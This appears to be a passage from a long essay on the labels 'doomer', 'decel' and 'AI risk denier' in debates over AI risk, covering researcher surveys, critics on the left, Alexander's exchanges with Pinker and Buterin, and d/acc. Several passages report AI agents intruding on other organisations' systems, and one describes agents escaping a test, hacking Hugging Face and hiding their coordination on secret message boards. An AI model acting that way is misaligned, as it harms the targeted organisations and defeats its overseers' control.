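Most AI researchers are doomers in the mildest of the word's three senses, which requires only that extinction be plausible enough to take seriously. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, though some of them may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction. Of those surveyed, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

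In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The same researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Evidently a good number of people believe there is a one in ten chance of disaster without concluding that everyone should slow down, so "decel" does not describe all of them.

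These surveys have critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as experts on the future and hides how uncertain they are. Its own survey, run in the summer of 2024, asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Of the 4,260 people whose answers it analysed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

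Grace, who has led all the probability surveys, defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid respondents, and didn't mention risk in the invitation. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that committed AI safety advocates didn't skew the result by being more likely to respond.

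Grace also says that only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted responded, compared with 15% in her own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. They analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4.3% of those invited. Grace's comparison is fairer, since people who abandoned the survey didn't give their opinions. But even with a 15% response rate, the people who didn't answer could easily think differently from those who did.

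The two surveys conflict less than their organisers' quarrel suggests. A researcher can think there's a 10% chance that AI eventually ends human control of the world and still worry most about fake videos, and a question that allows only one answer would miss the first worry. But someone who really believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing their children this decade would probably have mentioned it, so the 3% does suggest that in 2024 many researchers either did not take their own estimates very seriously or thought the danger was far off. Politicians can cite one survey from that year to say that most researchers are doomers, or the other to say that almost none are.

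"Decel" covers even more people. A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. Hendrix's five polls found that 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law against it. Still, even the lowest figure represents well over 100 million people, whereas Mike Solana had described a "handful of decel cult members".

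### Critics of doomerism on the left

AI ethics critics and left-wing writers also attack doomerism, but because they think it helps AI companies, whereas Marc Andreessen thought fear of AI would stop people from building it.

Doctorow wrote his essay just after the OpenAI crisis, when newspapers were writing a lot about doomers and accelerationists. He thought the two sides shared the same silly belief, that a program for predicting the next word would turn into a godlike mind if companies gave it enough data and computing power. He compared this to breeding faster and faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive. Like Torres, he and Molly White placed the two sides close together, with AI ethics critics far from both. He also borrowed Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a start-up's boasts about its product but calls the product terrifying.

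Andreessen's use of "doomer" could cover both Doctorow and the linguist Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of AI hype, because they worry about what AI does to people. Doctorow himself uses the word for someone who believes in superintelligence, so by his definition neither of them is a doomer. He doesn't hate AI, and he donates to a human rights group that used a language model to find police officers' names in the files of wrongful convictions, which helped it work for the release of innocent people. He also says that Bender isn't a reactionary who hates automation for its own sake.

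Doctorow's analogy is less convincing in one respect than when he made it. Hendrix reports that by October 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' computer systems, which people wouldn't expect a word predictor to do. Doctorow also thought the doomers believed that AI would become conscious, but their argument doesn't require that. He could still be right that the harm people suffer from today's systems deserves more attention than it gets.

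Lennard made a narrower argument in The Intercept in September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for a slowdown. She didn't claim to know whether the executives believed what they said, but she argued that talk of extinction was "highly convenient" and came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Philip Ball went further in the magazine Prospect that October. He thought the AI industry had imposed the whole story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He wanted people to challenge that framing rather than argue over probabilities, and he quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

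A week after Ball's article, Scott Alexander replied to people who call AI safety a corporate plot. He pointed out that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has turned to activism. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jacob Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives toned down their fears for the press.

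This is a strong answer to the charge of hype, because Amodei can't have been advertising a company he hadn't founded. It doesn't answer Lennard, who was writing about the effect of the warnings and not the reasons for them, since even a sincere warning can be a convenient distraction. Researchers could check whether this one was, for instance by counting how many articles newspapers ran about data centres before and after Coxon resigned. The polls are slight evidence that people can worry about both. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten Americans thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control.

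The left is divided on this. Zeteo, a left-leaning outlet, presented nine experts' warnings of extinction as worth taking seriously. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In its *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says that people can't trust the "self-interested billionaires" who run the industry but should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. She calls for strict regulation that covers both existing and future harm, with advice from independent experts and the communities most affected.

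Greer also wanted Congress to avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". So in one statement she agreed with Lennard about the executives, with Hinton about the danger and with Andreessen about regulatory capture. Neither "doomer" nor "decel" would give a reader much idea of her views.

### When different motives produce the same law

The best argument for grouping these people together is that they often end up on the same side politically. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Twenty fear extinction, twenty want to protect jobs and fifteen represent towns that don't want data centres. No group can pass anything alone, but together they have 55 votes for a moratorium on new data centres. A company that planned to build one is blocked whatever the members' reasons. A lobbyist who has to count votes might reasonably want one word for all 55, and Smith's test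 provides it.

Labow's poll suggests that a coalition like this could be very large, but it would also be fragile. If the company offered to build in the desert and generate its own electricity, the fifteen members from the towns would have what they wanted and could leave the coalition. Generous payments to people who lose their jobs might win over some of the next twenty. The members who fear extinction would gain nothing from either offer, because the AI is as dangerous in the desert as anywhere else. They might accept a data centre next to a school if it ran only small medical programs, but that would not protect the neighbours' water supply.

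Coalitions are also a poor guide to what people have in common. Accelerationists, effective altruists, AI safety advocates and AI ethics critics all signed the joint statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Grouping people by the documents they sign or the laws they back would therefore class some accelerationists as decels.

Smith's test is also hard to apply because the long-run effects of caution are hard to know. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 did much to turn the public against nuclear power. An engineer who had delayed reactors in the early 1970s to demand better safety systems would have looked like a decel at the time. If her delay had prevented an accident, there might be more nuclear power today. AI safety advocates sometimes argue that caution now could likewise lead to wider use of AI later. They can't prove this, but pointing to the delay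 doesn't rule it out.

Even where the effects are the same, different people need different evidence to be persuaded. Smith answered opponents of the Covid vaccines with death rates, which is the right kind of evidence for a dispute about whether vaccines save lives. The resident near the data centre needs figures on water and noise, and Doctorow would want to know who gets hurt when the system makes a mistake. Yudkowsky could accept everything Smith said about vaccines, solar panels and nuclear reactors and still have no reason to think anyone can control a superintelligent AI.

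## How the people labelled have answered

Some AI safety advocates have asked people to stop saying "doomer". Ruby, the LessWrong writer who had noticed that the label turned an estimate into an identity, made the fullest case against it in 2023. The post was mainly for people in Ruby's own social circle who had picked up the word without meaning any harm, including staff at effective altruist organisations, rather than for accelerationists.

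Ruby borrowed an idea from the investor Paul Graham, who thought that people argue so uselessly about politics and religion because their opinions on these subjects have become part of their identity. The same could happen with estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose a researcher whose friends all call themselves doomers reads something that makes her think the risk is nearer 5% than 80%. She can easily tell them if "doomer" is only shorthand for an estimate, but if it's the name of their group, telling them would mean announcing that she was leaving it. She may therefore prefer not to examine the evidence too carefully.

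The word "doomer" can't be the whole problem, because people can be pressured to conform even when nobody says it. Ruby admitted reacting with surprise when somebody gave an unexpected p(doom), and regretted putting that pressure on them. One reader replied that the tribalism came from social media, where people post for their followers, and that changing a single word would make almost no difference.

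Ruby suggested that people say what they mean, for example "people who put the chance of doom above 80%". Ruby thought the extra length might be an advantage because it discourages people from talking about each other instead of the arguments.

A commenter answered that critics had no better word, because the movement used to call itself the "AI safety community" or the "AI alignment community" but Eliezer Yudkowsky had campaigned against both names. The commenter argued that other people needed some name for the movement, since its members were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme. The commenter preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one, but promised to switch if the movement agreed on a replacement.

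The commenter was right that Ruby's phrase wouldn't fit in a headline. But critics of a political programme can name the programme, as in "supporters of a pause", which is short, accurate and polite. That phrase leaves out AI safety advocates who don't want a pause, but critics of a pause aren't arguing against them.

Another commenter used "doomer" to mean someone who believes that doom is likely, that AI will become dangerous before it has changed the world much, and that advanced systems will pursue their goals very rationally. This commenter proposed the term "MIRI-style pessimist", after Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ruby liked it. The term is exact only for readers who already know what people at MIRI think.

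### Names that didn't catch on

Yudkowsky replaced "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought academics now used "AI safety" for topics that were easier to publish and get funded. One reader suspected that he was confusing AI safety with AI ethics. A MIRI (2023) post from 21 March refers to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", presumably including the older word because some readers wouldn't have recognised the new one. In May, Worley (2023) used *AI Notkilleveryoneism* as a title. Worley was pleased that people could now talk more openly about the danger, but said it still felt weird to discuss stakes "higher than merely killing all humans". Even an early user of the name, then, seems to have thought it left something out.

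The name is awkward to say, with at least seven syllables where "doomer" has two. It also commits its users to a very specific concern, that AI will kill everyone. Some people in the field avoided the term for that reason, since someone might instead worry that AI could seize power and leave a few million people alive. The name is unfair to opponents too, because it implies that they want AI to kill everyone. Beff Jezos, for example, doesn't want that and thinks it won't happen.

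The older names had problems too. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a longtime researcher in the field, describes a colleague who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The essay adds that five years earlier the colleague might have said the opposite. Changing the name may therefore help only for a while, because people who think a group is crazy will eventually think the same of its new name.

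Nevin Freeman also looked for an alternative to "doomer" and ended up with "AI prepper". The term has an unfortunate history, because preppers stockpile supplies for the end of civilisation, much like the oil doomers whom the Toronto Star met in the 2000s. It is also inaccurate, because AI safety advocates want to prevent a disaster rather than survive one that other people may not, and stockpiled supplies wouldn't help in the disaster they want to prevent.

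Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" as a short name. It's politer than "doomer" but covers too many people. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, for example, are very pessimistic about AI but fiercely criticize the people Ruby meant. The opposite label, "AI optimist", is no clearer. It could describe both someone who expects governments to agree on a treaty against superintelligence and someone who expects AI to replace humanity and looks forward to it. Another forum writer proposed "AI strategist" for people like Yoshua Bengio, but a reader who called himself an AI optimist found that post close to insulting because it compared the other side to extremists.

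These names had little chance of spreading, because critics and journalists most often needed a word for AI safety advocates. The critics had no reason to adopt a kinder word, and the journalists already had one that their readers recognised. It isn't surprising that the advocates couldn't agree on a name, since it would have to suit both Yudkowsky and a civil servant who puts the risk at 5%.

### People who call themselves doomers

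Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studied AI safety circles in the San Francisco Bay Area, said he had "never heard of anyone in AI safety" who called themselves a doomer. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* quotes him, but also says that people sometimes apply the word to themselves. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, told the same site that "doomer" was "basically a group signifier". In his view, using the word signals that the speaker belongs to effective accelerationism (e/acc) and considers the person being labelled an opponent.

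Kaplan may well have been right about the researchers he met, but Emmett Shear had written "I'm a doomer" in August 2023. Liron Shapira, an investor and entrepreneur, hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on which he argues with guests about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The podcast's *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* reproduces an interview whose host introduces Shapira as someone who "considers himself a doomer". Shapira puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%.

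Shapira uses "doomer" cheerfully. A March 2025 episode of Doom Debates is titled *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*, and another, "DOOMER vs. BUILDER", sets him against the software engineer Devin Elliot. The show's stated mission is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction from AGI" and to create a place for good debate about it. The show notes also include an appeal to support MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Shapira has accepted another insult in the same spirit, remarking that "fearmongering gets a bad rap".

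An insult loses much of its force when its target puts it in the title of his own show, as Shapira did. Rationalists had some success adopting "rats" after people began calling them that, and the name now bothers few of them. Shapira's use of the word also tells listeners straight away what he thinks, without caution that might make them wonder whether he is serious.

Embracing the label has drawbacks, however. Ruby's worry about identity applies more strongly to someone who has made the identity his brand. If Shapira came to think the risk was 2%, he would have to rename his podcast. He also gives the word a particular meaning, so people may assume that a listener who accepts "doomer" because she puts the risk at 10% shares his estimate of 50%. And "DOOMER vs. BUILDER" repeats Jezos's claim that people who want to slow technology down "aren't builders", although Shapira has started companies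 himself.

It's hard to say how many people Shapira has persuaded. In one interview, he discussed the 30,000 hours people had spent watching his show and why only one of his guests had changed their mind. A forum writer who debated him in front of an audience raised their p(doom) from 3.38% to 17.42% over the following year, but AI progress during that year may explain the change better than Shapira's arguments do.

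Noah Smith, who had become much more worried about AI himself, told Shapira on the podcast that Shapira and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policies adopted was "nil". Smith blamed their way of talking to officials, which he thought would suit a discussion on LessWrong but put powerful people off. The word "doomer", which wasn't part of Smith's complaint, could have the same effect, since a senator who finds Shapira's argument convincing may still not want to be photographed with a self-described doomer.

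### Answering the charge instead of the word

Scott Alexander had half accepted the word in 2023. In October 2026 he answered an accusation that often comes with it, that warnings about AI are a scheme to enrich AI companies. He describes three versions of the accusation, in which the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from the harms AI already does, or seeking regulatory capture. He considers the last the most popular.

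Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments. One is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties. He cites the survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Yann LeCun. Of the three, LeCun is the one who runs a $3 billion AI company, and he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

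This is strong evidence that people don't need a salary from an AI company to fear AI. It's weaker evidence that outsiders fear it "just as" much, because Alexander doesn't cite a matching survey of company employees. The resignations don't make up for this, because people who quit over the dangers of AI are a poor guide to what the colleagues who stayed think.

Alexander next argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He traces Dario Amodei's concern back to 2013. In July 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate, because he feared they would otherwise race each other and neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body like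 NATO. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from The New Yorker, that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?"

Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down closely resembles what he wanted in 2017, but he could still profit if regulators restricted less careful competitors. That possibility is not a reason to reject regulation, though his sincerity doesn't justify letting him write the rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic has responded that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

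Alexander's last argument is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because a company that tells customers its product may kill them risks losing sales, and one that tells governments the same thing risks restrictions on its models, like those the Trump administration imposed on Anthropic that June. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, so this argument is much less conclusive than the one about 2013 and 2017.

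Some critics had already granted most of what Alexander was arguing for. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Karpf wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the warnings were sincere and not just marketing. But he didn't think their sincerity was a reason to believe them, since nearly everybody in AI safety also belonged to the rationalist community and might have absorbed the same mistaken ideas. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That criticism could be true even if every doomer were honest, so to answer it, an advocate would have to discuss particular rules and which developers could afford to follow them.

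Amodei has tried to shed the "doomer" label by talking about what AI could do for people. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described how AI might cure most diseases and reduce poverty, and said people were wrong to conclude from his warnings that he was a doomer. Trump's allies still made him the face of "doomerism" two years later. They objected to the rules he wanted, and his enthusiasm about medicine didn't address that objection.

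### Alexander's argument with Steven Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker used the "doomer" label more carefully than most critics. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepted that the dangers of AI were real but thought that "doomerism may be counterproductive". His second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". By this distinction, someone can work to make AI safer without being a doomer, which Sacks doesn't allow for in most of his statements.

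Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker preferred to argue in writing and replied with an open letter. One of his objections was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligent AI, which they imagine as all-knowing. He thinks an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

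Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needed only a common-sense idea of intelligence, on which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He reminded Pinker of their 2022 debate, in which he had predicted that larger models would overcome the failures of existing ones and Pinker had doubted it. Models at the time couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. GPT-4 could, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

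Alexander also argued that intelligence behaves rather like a single quantity. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is why IQ tests work. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and making political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

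He has the stronger argument about progress, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A brilliant AI may still have to wait six weeks for cells to grow in a dish, which could slow down its inventions, whether they are medicines or weapons. That is a reason to expect a slower catastrophe, but not to expect none, because an AI doesn't have to know everything to be dangerous. Humans, for example, drove many species to extinction while they were wrong about nearly all of biology.

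Besides making arguments, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade a duel. Readers who disliked "doomer" for being personal could fairly object to these remarks for the same reason.

### Vitalik Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, set out his own position instead of defending either side in the essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, about six weeks after Marc Andreessen's manifesto. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), reproduces long passages from the essay with comments. It shows that Buterin agreed with accelerationists that technology had done enormous good and that a decade of delay would have "incredibly high" costs. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies because it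 was a new kind of mind that might overtake ours. He called human extinction a speculative hypothesis but took it seriously.

Buterin's main point was that the direction of technological development matters as well as its speed. Some inventions make it easier to attack people, others make it easier to protect them, and companies that maximise profit won't automatically choose the protective ones. He called his position "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration, as in e/acc.

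An example shows how this differs from speeding up or slowing down all research. Suppose scientists are five years from a cheap tool for designing viruses and eight years from a monitoring system that would catch any outbreak at once. People would be exposed for three years. If all research went at half speed, the two inventions would take ten and sixteen years, and people would be exposed for six. If all research went twice as fast, they would be exposed for eighteen months. If enough scientists moved from the tool to the monitoring system, people might never be exposed at all.

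The example gives accelerationists a real argument against slowing everything down. But most AI safety advocates want to slow only AI, or only the most powerful AI, while researchers catch up on ways to control it, which is closer to moving the scientists. The example also assumes that the defence will work, and nobody has shown that any defence would hold against a system that plans better than its designers. Defensive inventions can also be hard to identify, since an AI that finds flaws in software is equally useful to people who repair them and people who exploit them.

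Buterin shared the fear of concentrated power that had turned Bayeslord against effective altruism. He complained of plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He pointed out that OpenAI could serve more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and worried that similar methods would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, keep control of a whole country. An army of robots would also remove a check on power, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or start a pointless war.

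He also acknowledged a difficulty for his own view, which is that decentralised groups are much worse at responding to harm than at rewarding good work. He drew this conclusion from a programme he had advised, in which a community of cryptocurrency users decided together which public projects to fund. When some of the money went to Twitter personalities whom many people disliked, he proposed that users should also be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He thought this difficulty explained why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about responding to harm to a central board. Stopping a dangerous AI project is such a decision, so d/acc is weakest on the problem that most concerns AI safety advocates.

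Nielsen was sympathetic but noted that Buterin didn't say how to make markets pay for defensive technology. He added that people have sometimes made progress by giving up a technology, as they did with asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He liked that d/acc lacked the simplicity of "either e/acc or AI doomerism", but observed that movements with good labels tend to acquire tribes. Unlike "notkilleveryoneism", "d/acc" is a good label because it's short, describes what its supporters are for, and uses a form that accelerationists had already made fashionable.

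By late 2026 Buterin was arguing with Alexander, whom he had admired since his teens. In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, Alexander criticised the "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) view that cautious AI companies must stop at once, whatever their rivals do, and that their worried employees should resign. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Under Plan C, his fallback if governments can't agree on a pause, the careful companies would stay ahead of the careless ones, then pause together at the last moment and use their lead to work on alignment. He thinks unilateral stopping would ruin Plan C while hardly improving the chances of Plan A. He complained that newcomers to AI safety took Plan C for "some kind of accelerationist plot".

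Four weeks later, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin compared Plan C to an openly domineering plan that an American technology entrepreneur had posted on X. He thought Alexander's plan was wiser and better intentioned, but functionally almost identical, because in both plans the good guys race to build dangerous AI before the bad guys can. He saw both as part of a shift towards "accelerationist jingoism".

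Buterin and Alexander both take the risk of extinction seriously, yet Buterin was accusing Alexander of accelerationism. He was judging the plan by its effects, as Noah Smith had done when he called people decels for opposing solar power. Alexander's plan does look like the entrepreneur's until the last few months, when only Alexander's companies are supposed to stop. That difference matters only if companies that have spent years racing would stop, and Buterin has good reason to question whether they would.

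### Names for the other side

AI safety advocates and their allies have some hostile labels of their own. A commenter on Ruby's post imagined critics replying, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When another reader asked whether anyone had used that term, the commenter recalled a meme from an AI safety account on Twitter but couldn't find it. The phrase appeared in a national magazine in September 2026, when The Nation published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

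Futrelle's main evidence is what AI agents did that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

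"Denier" recalls people who deny the Holocaust or climate change, so it accuses someone of rejecting established facts. It would suit a person who insisted that the agents had never hacked anyone, but not one who accepts every detail of the investigation and expects companies to fix the problem, which is a forecast. Cotra's 50% is also a judgement, though an informed one, because nobody can look up how far away a takeover is.

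Most of the objections to "doomer" also apply to "AI risk denier". Opponents chose it, it describes a type of person, and it's unclear which risk the person denies. LeCun, for example, doesn't expect extinction but could still worry about fraud. "AI risk sceptic" would be fairer, since people who doubt the risk could comfortably call themselves that.

The two sides also call each other cults. Andreessen had compared the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult, and Mike Solana had blamed "decel cult members" for Sam Altman's dismissal. Buterin wrote in 2026 that anyone who believes superintelligent AI may be less than three years from being able to destroy the world would naturally look at the laboratories building it anyway and ask, "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" He at least gave a reason that readers can check, which is that some people at the laboratories say their work may kill everyone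 and still carry on. But their behavior has other possible explanations. Alexander's is that a careful company may do less harm by staying in the race than by leaving it to others.

Outsiders sometimes wrongly attribute the accelerationist movement's most alarming opinion to all its members, much as some people assume that every doomer is a fatalist. Kaplan told TechTarget that accelerationists would consider it good for AI to wipe out humanity because intelligence would advance. Some may think so, and the founders' 2022 principles didn't require future civilisation to be biological. But Jezos put the chance of such a catastrophe at practically zero, and Andreessen promised that AI would save lives.

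In his reply to Alexander, Buterin quoted an old essay of Alexander's that helps explain what is wrong with these labels. Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric, because they work equally well for anybody. "Doomer", "denier" and "cult" are symmetric too, since accelerationists and AI safety advocates can use such words just as effectively when they are wrong about how dangerous AI is.

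Peter Clarke, who interviewed Shapira on friendly terms in 2026, agrees with accelerationists but also criticizes them. He discusses a dispute over PLZDONTKILLUS, a month-long residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. After the writer Aella advertised it on X, Andreessen responded that the core of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift", and that young people outside the core believed its propaganda and ruined their lives. Jezos called the project "evil" and predicted that the videos would cause mass anxiety, which he considered more dangerous than AI products.

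Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, thinks most onlookers would sympathise with Aella. He argues that every invention as powerful as AI has killed people, even when things turned out fairly well. The printing press helped cause religious wars, and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities before they became a deterrent. He expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if it ends disease. He thinks accelerationists must know this, and that they seem "a little psychopathic" when they cheer for progress without mentioning it.

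"Psychopathic" is an even worse word than "doomer", since it suggests a mental disorder. But Clarke uses it to describe the impression accelerationists make, and says he would join them over the doomers every time. Accelerationists can also answer his argument. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but few of us think everyone who sells them is heartless, because we know what cars are for and roughly how much harm they do. An accelerationist could say how many deaths he expects AI to cause, how many he expects it to prevent, and how he would improve the balance.
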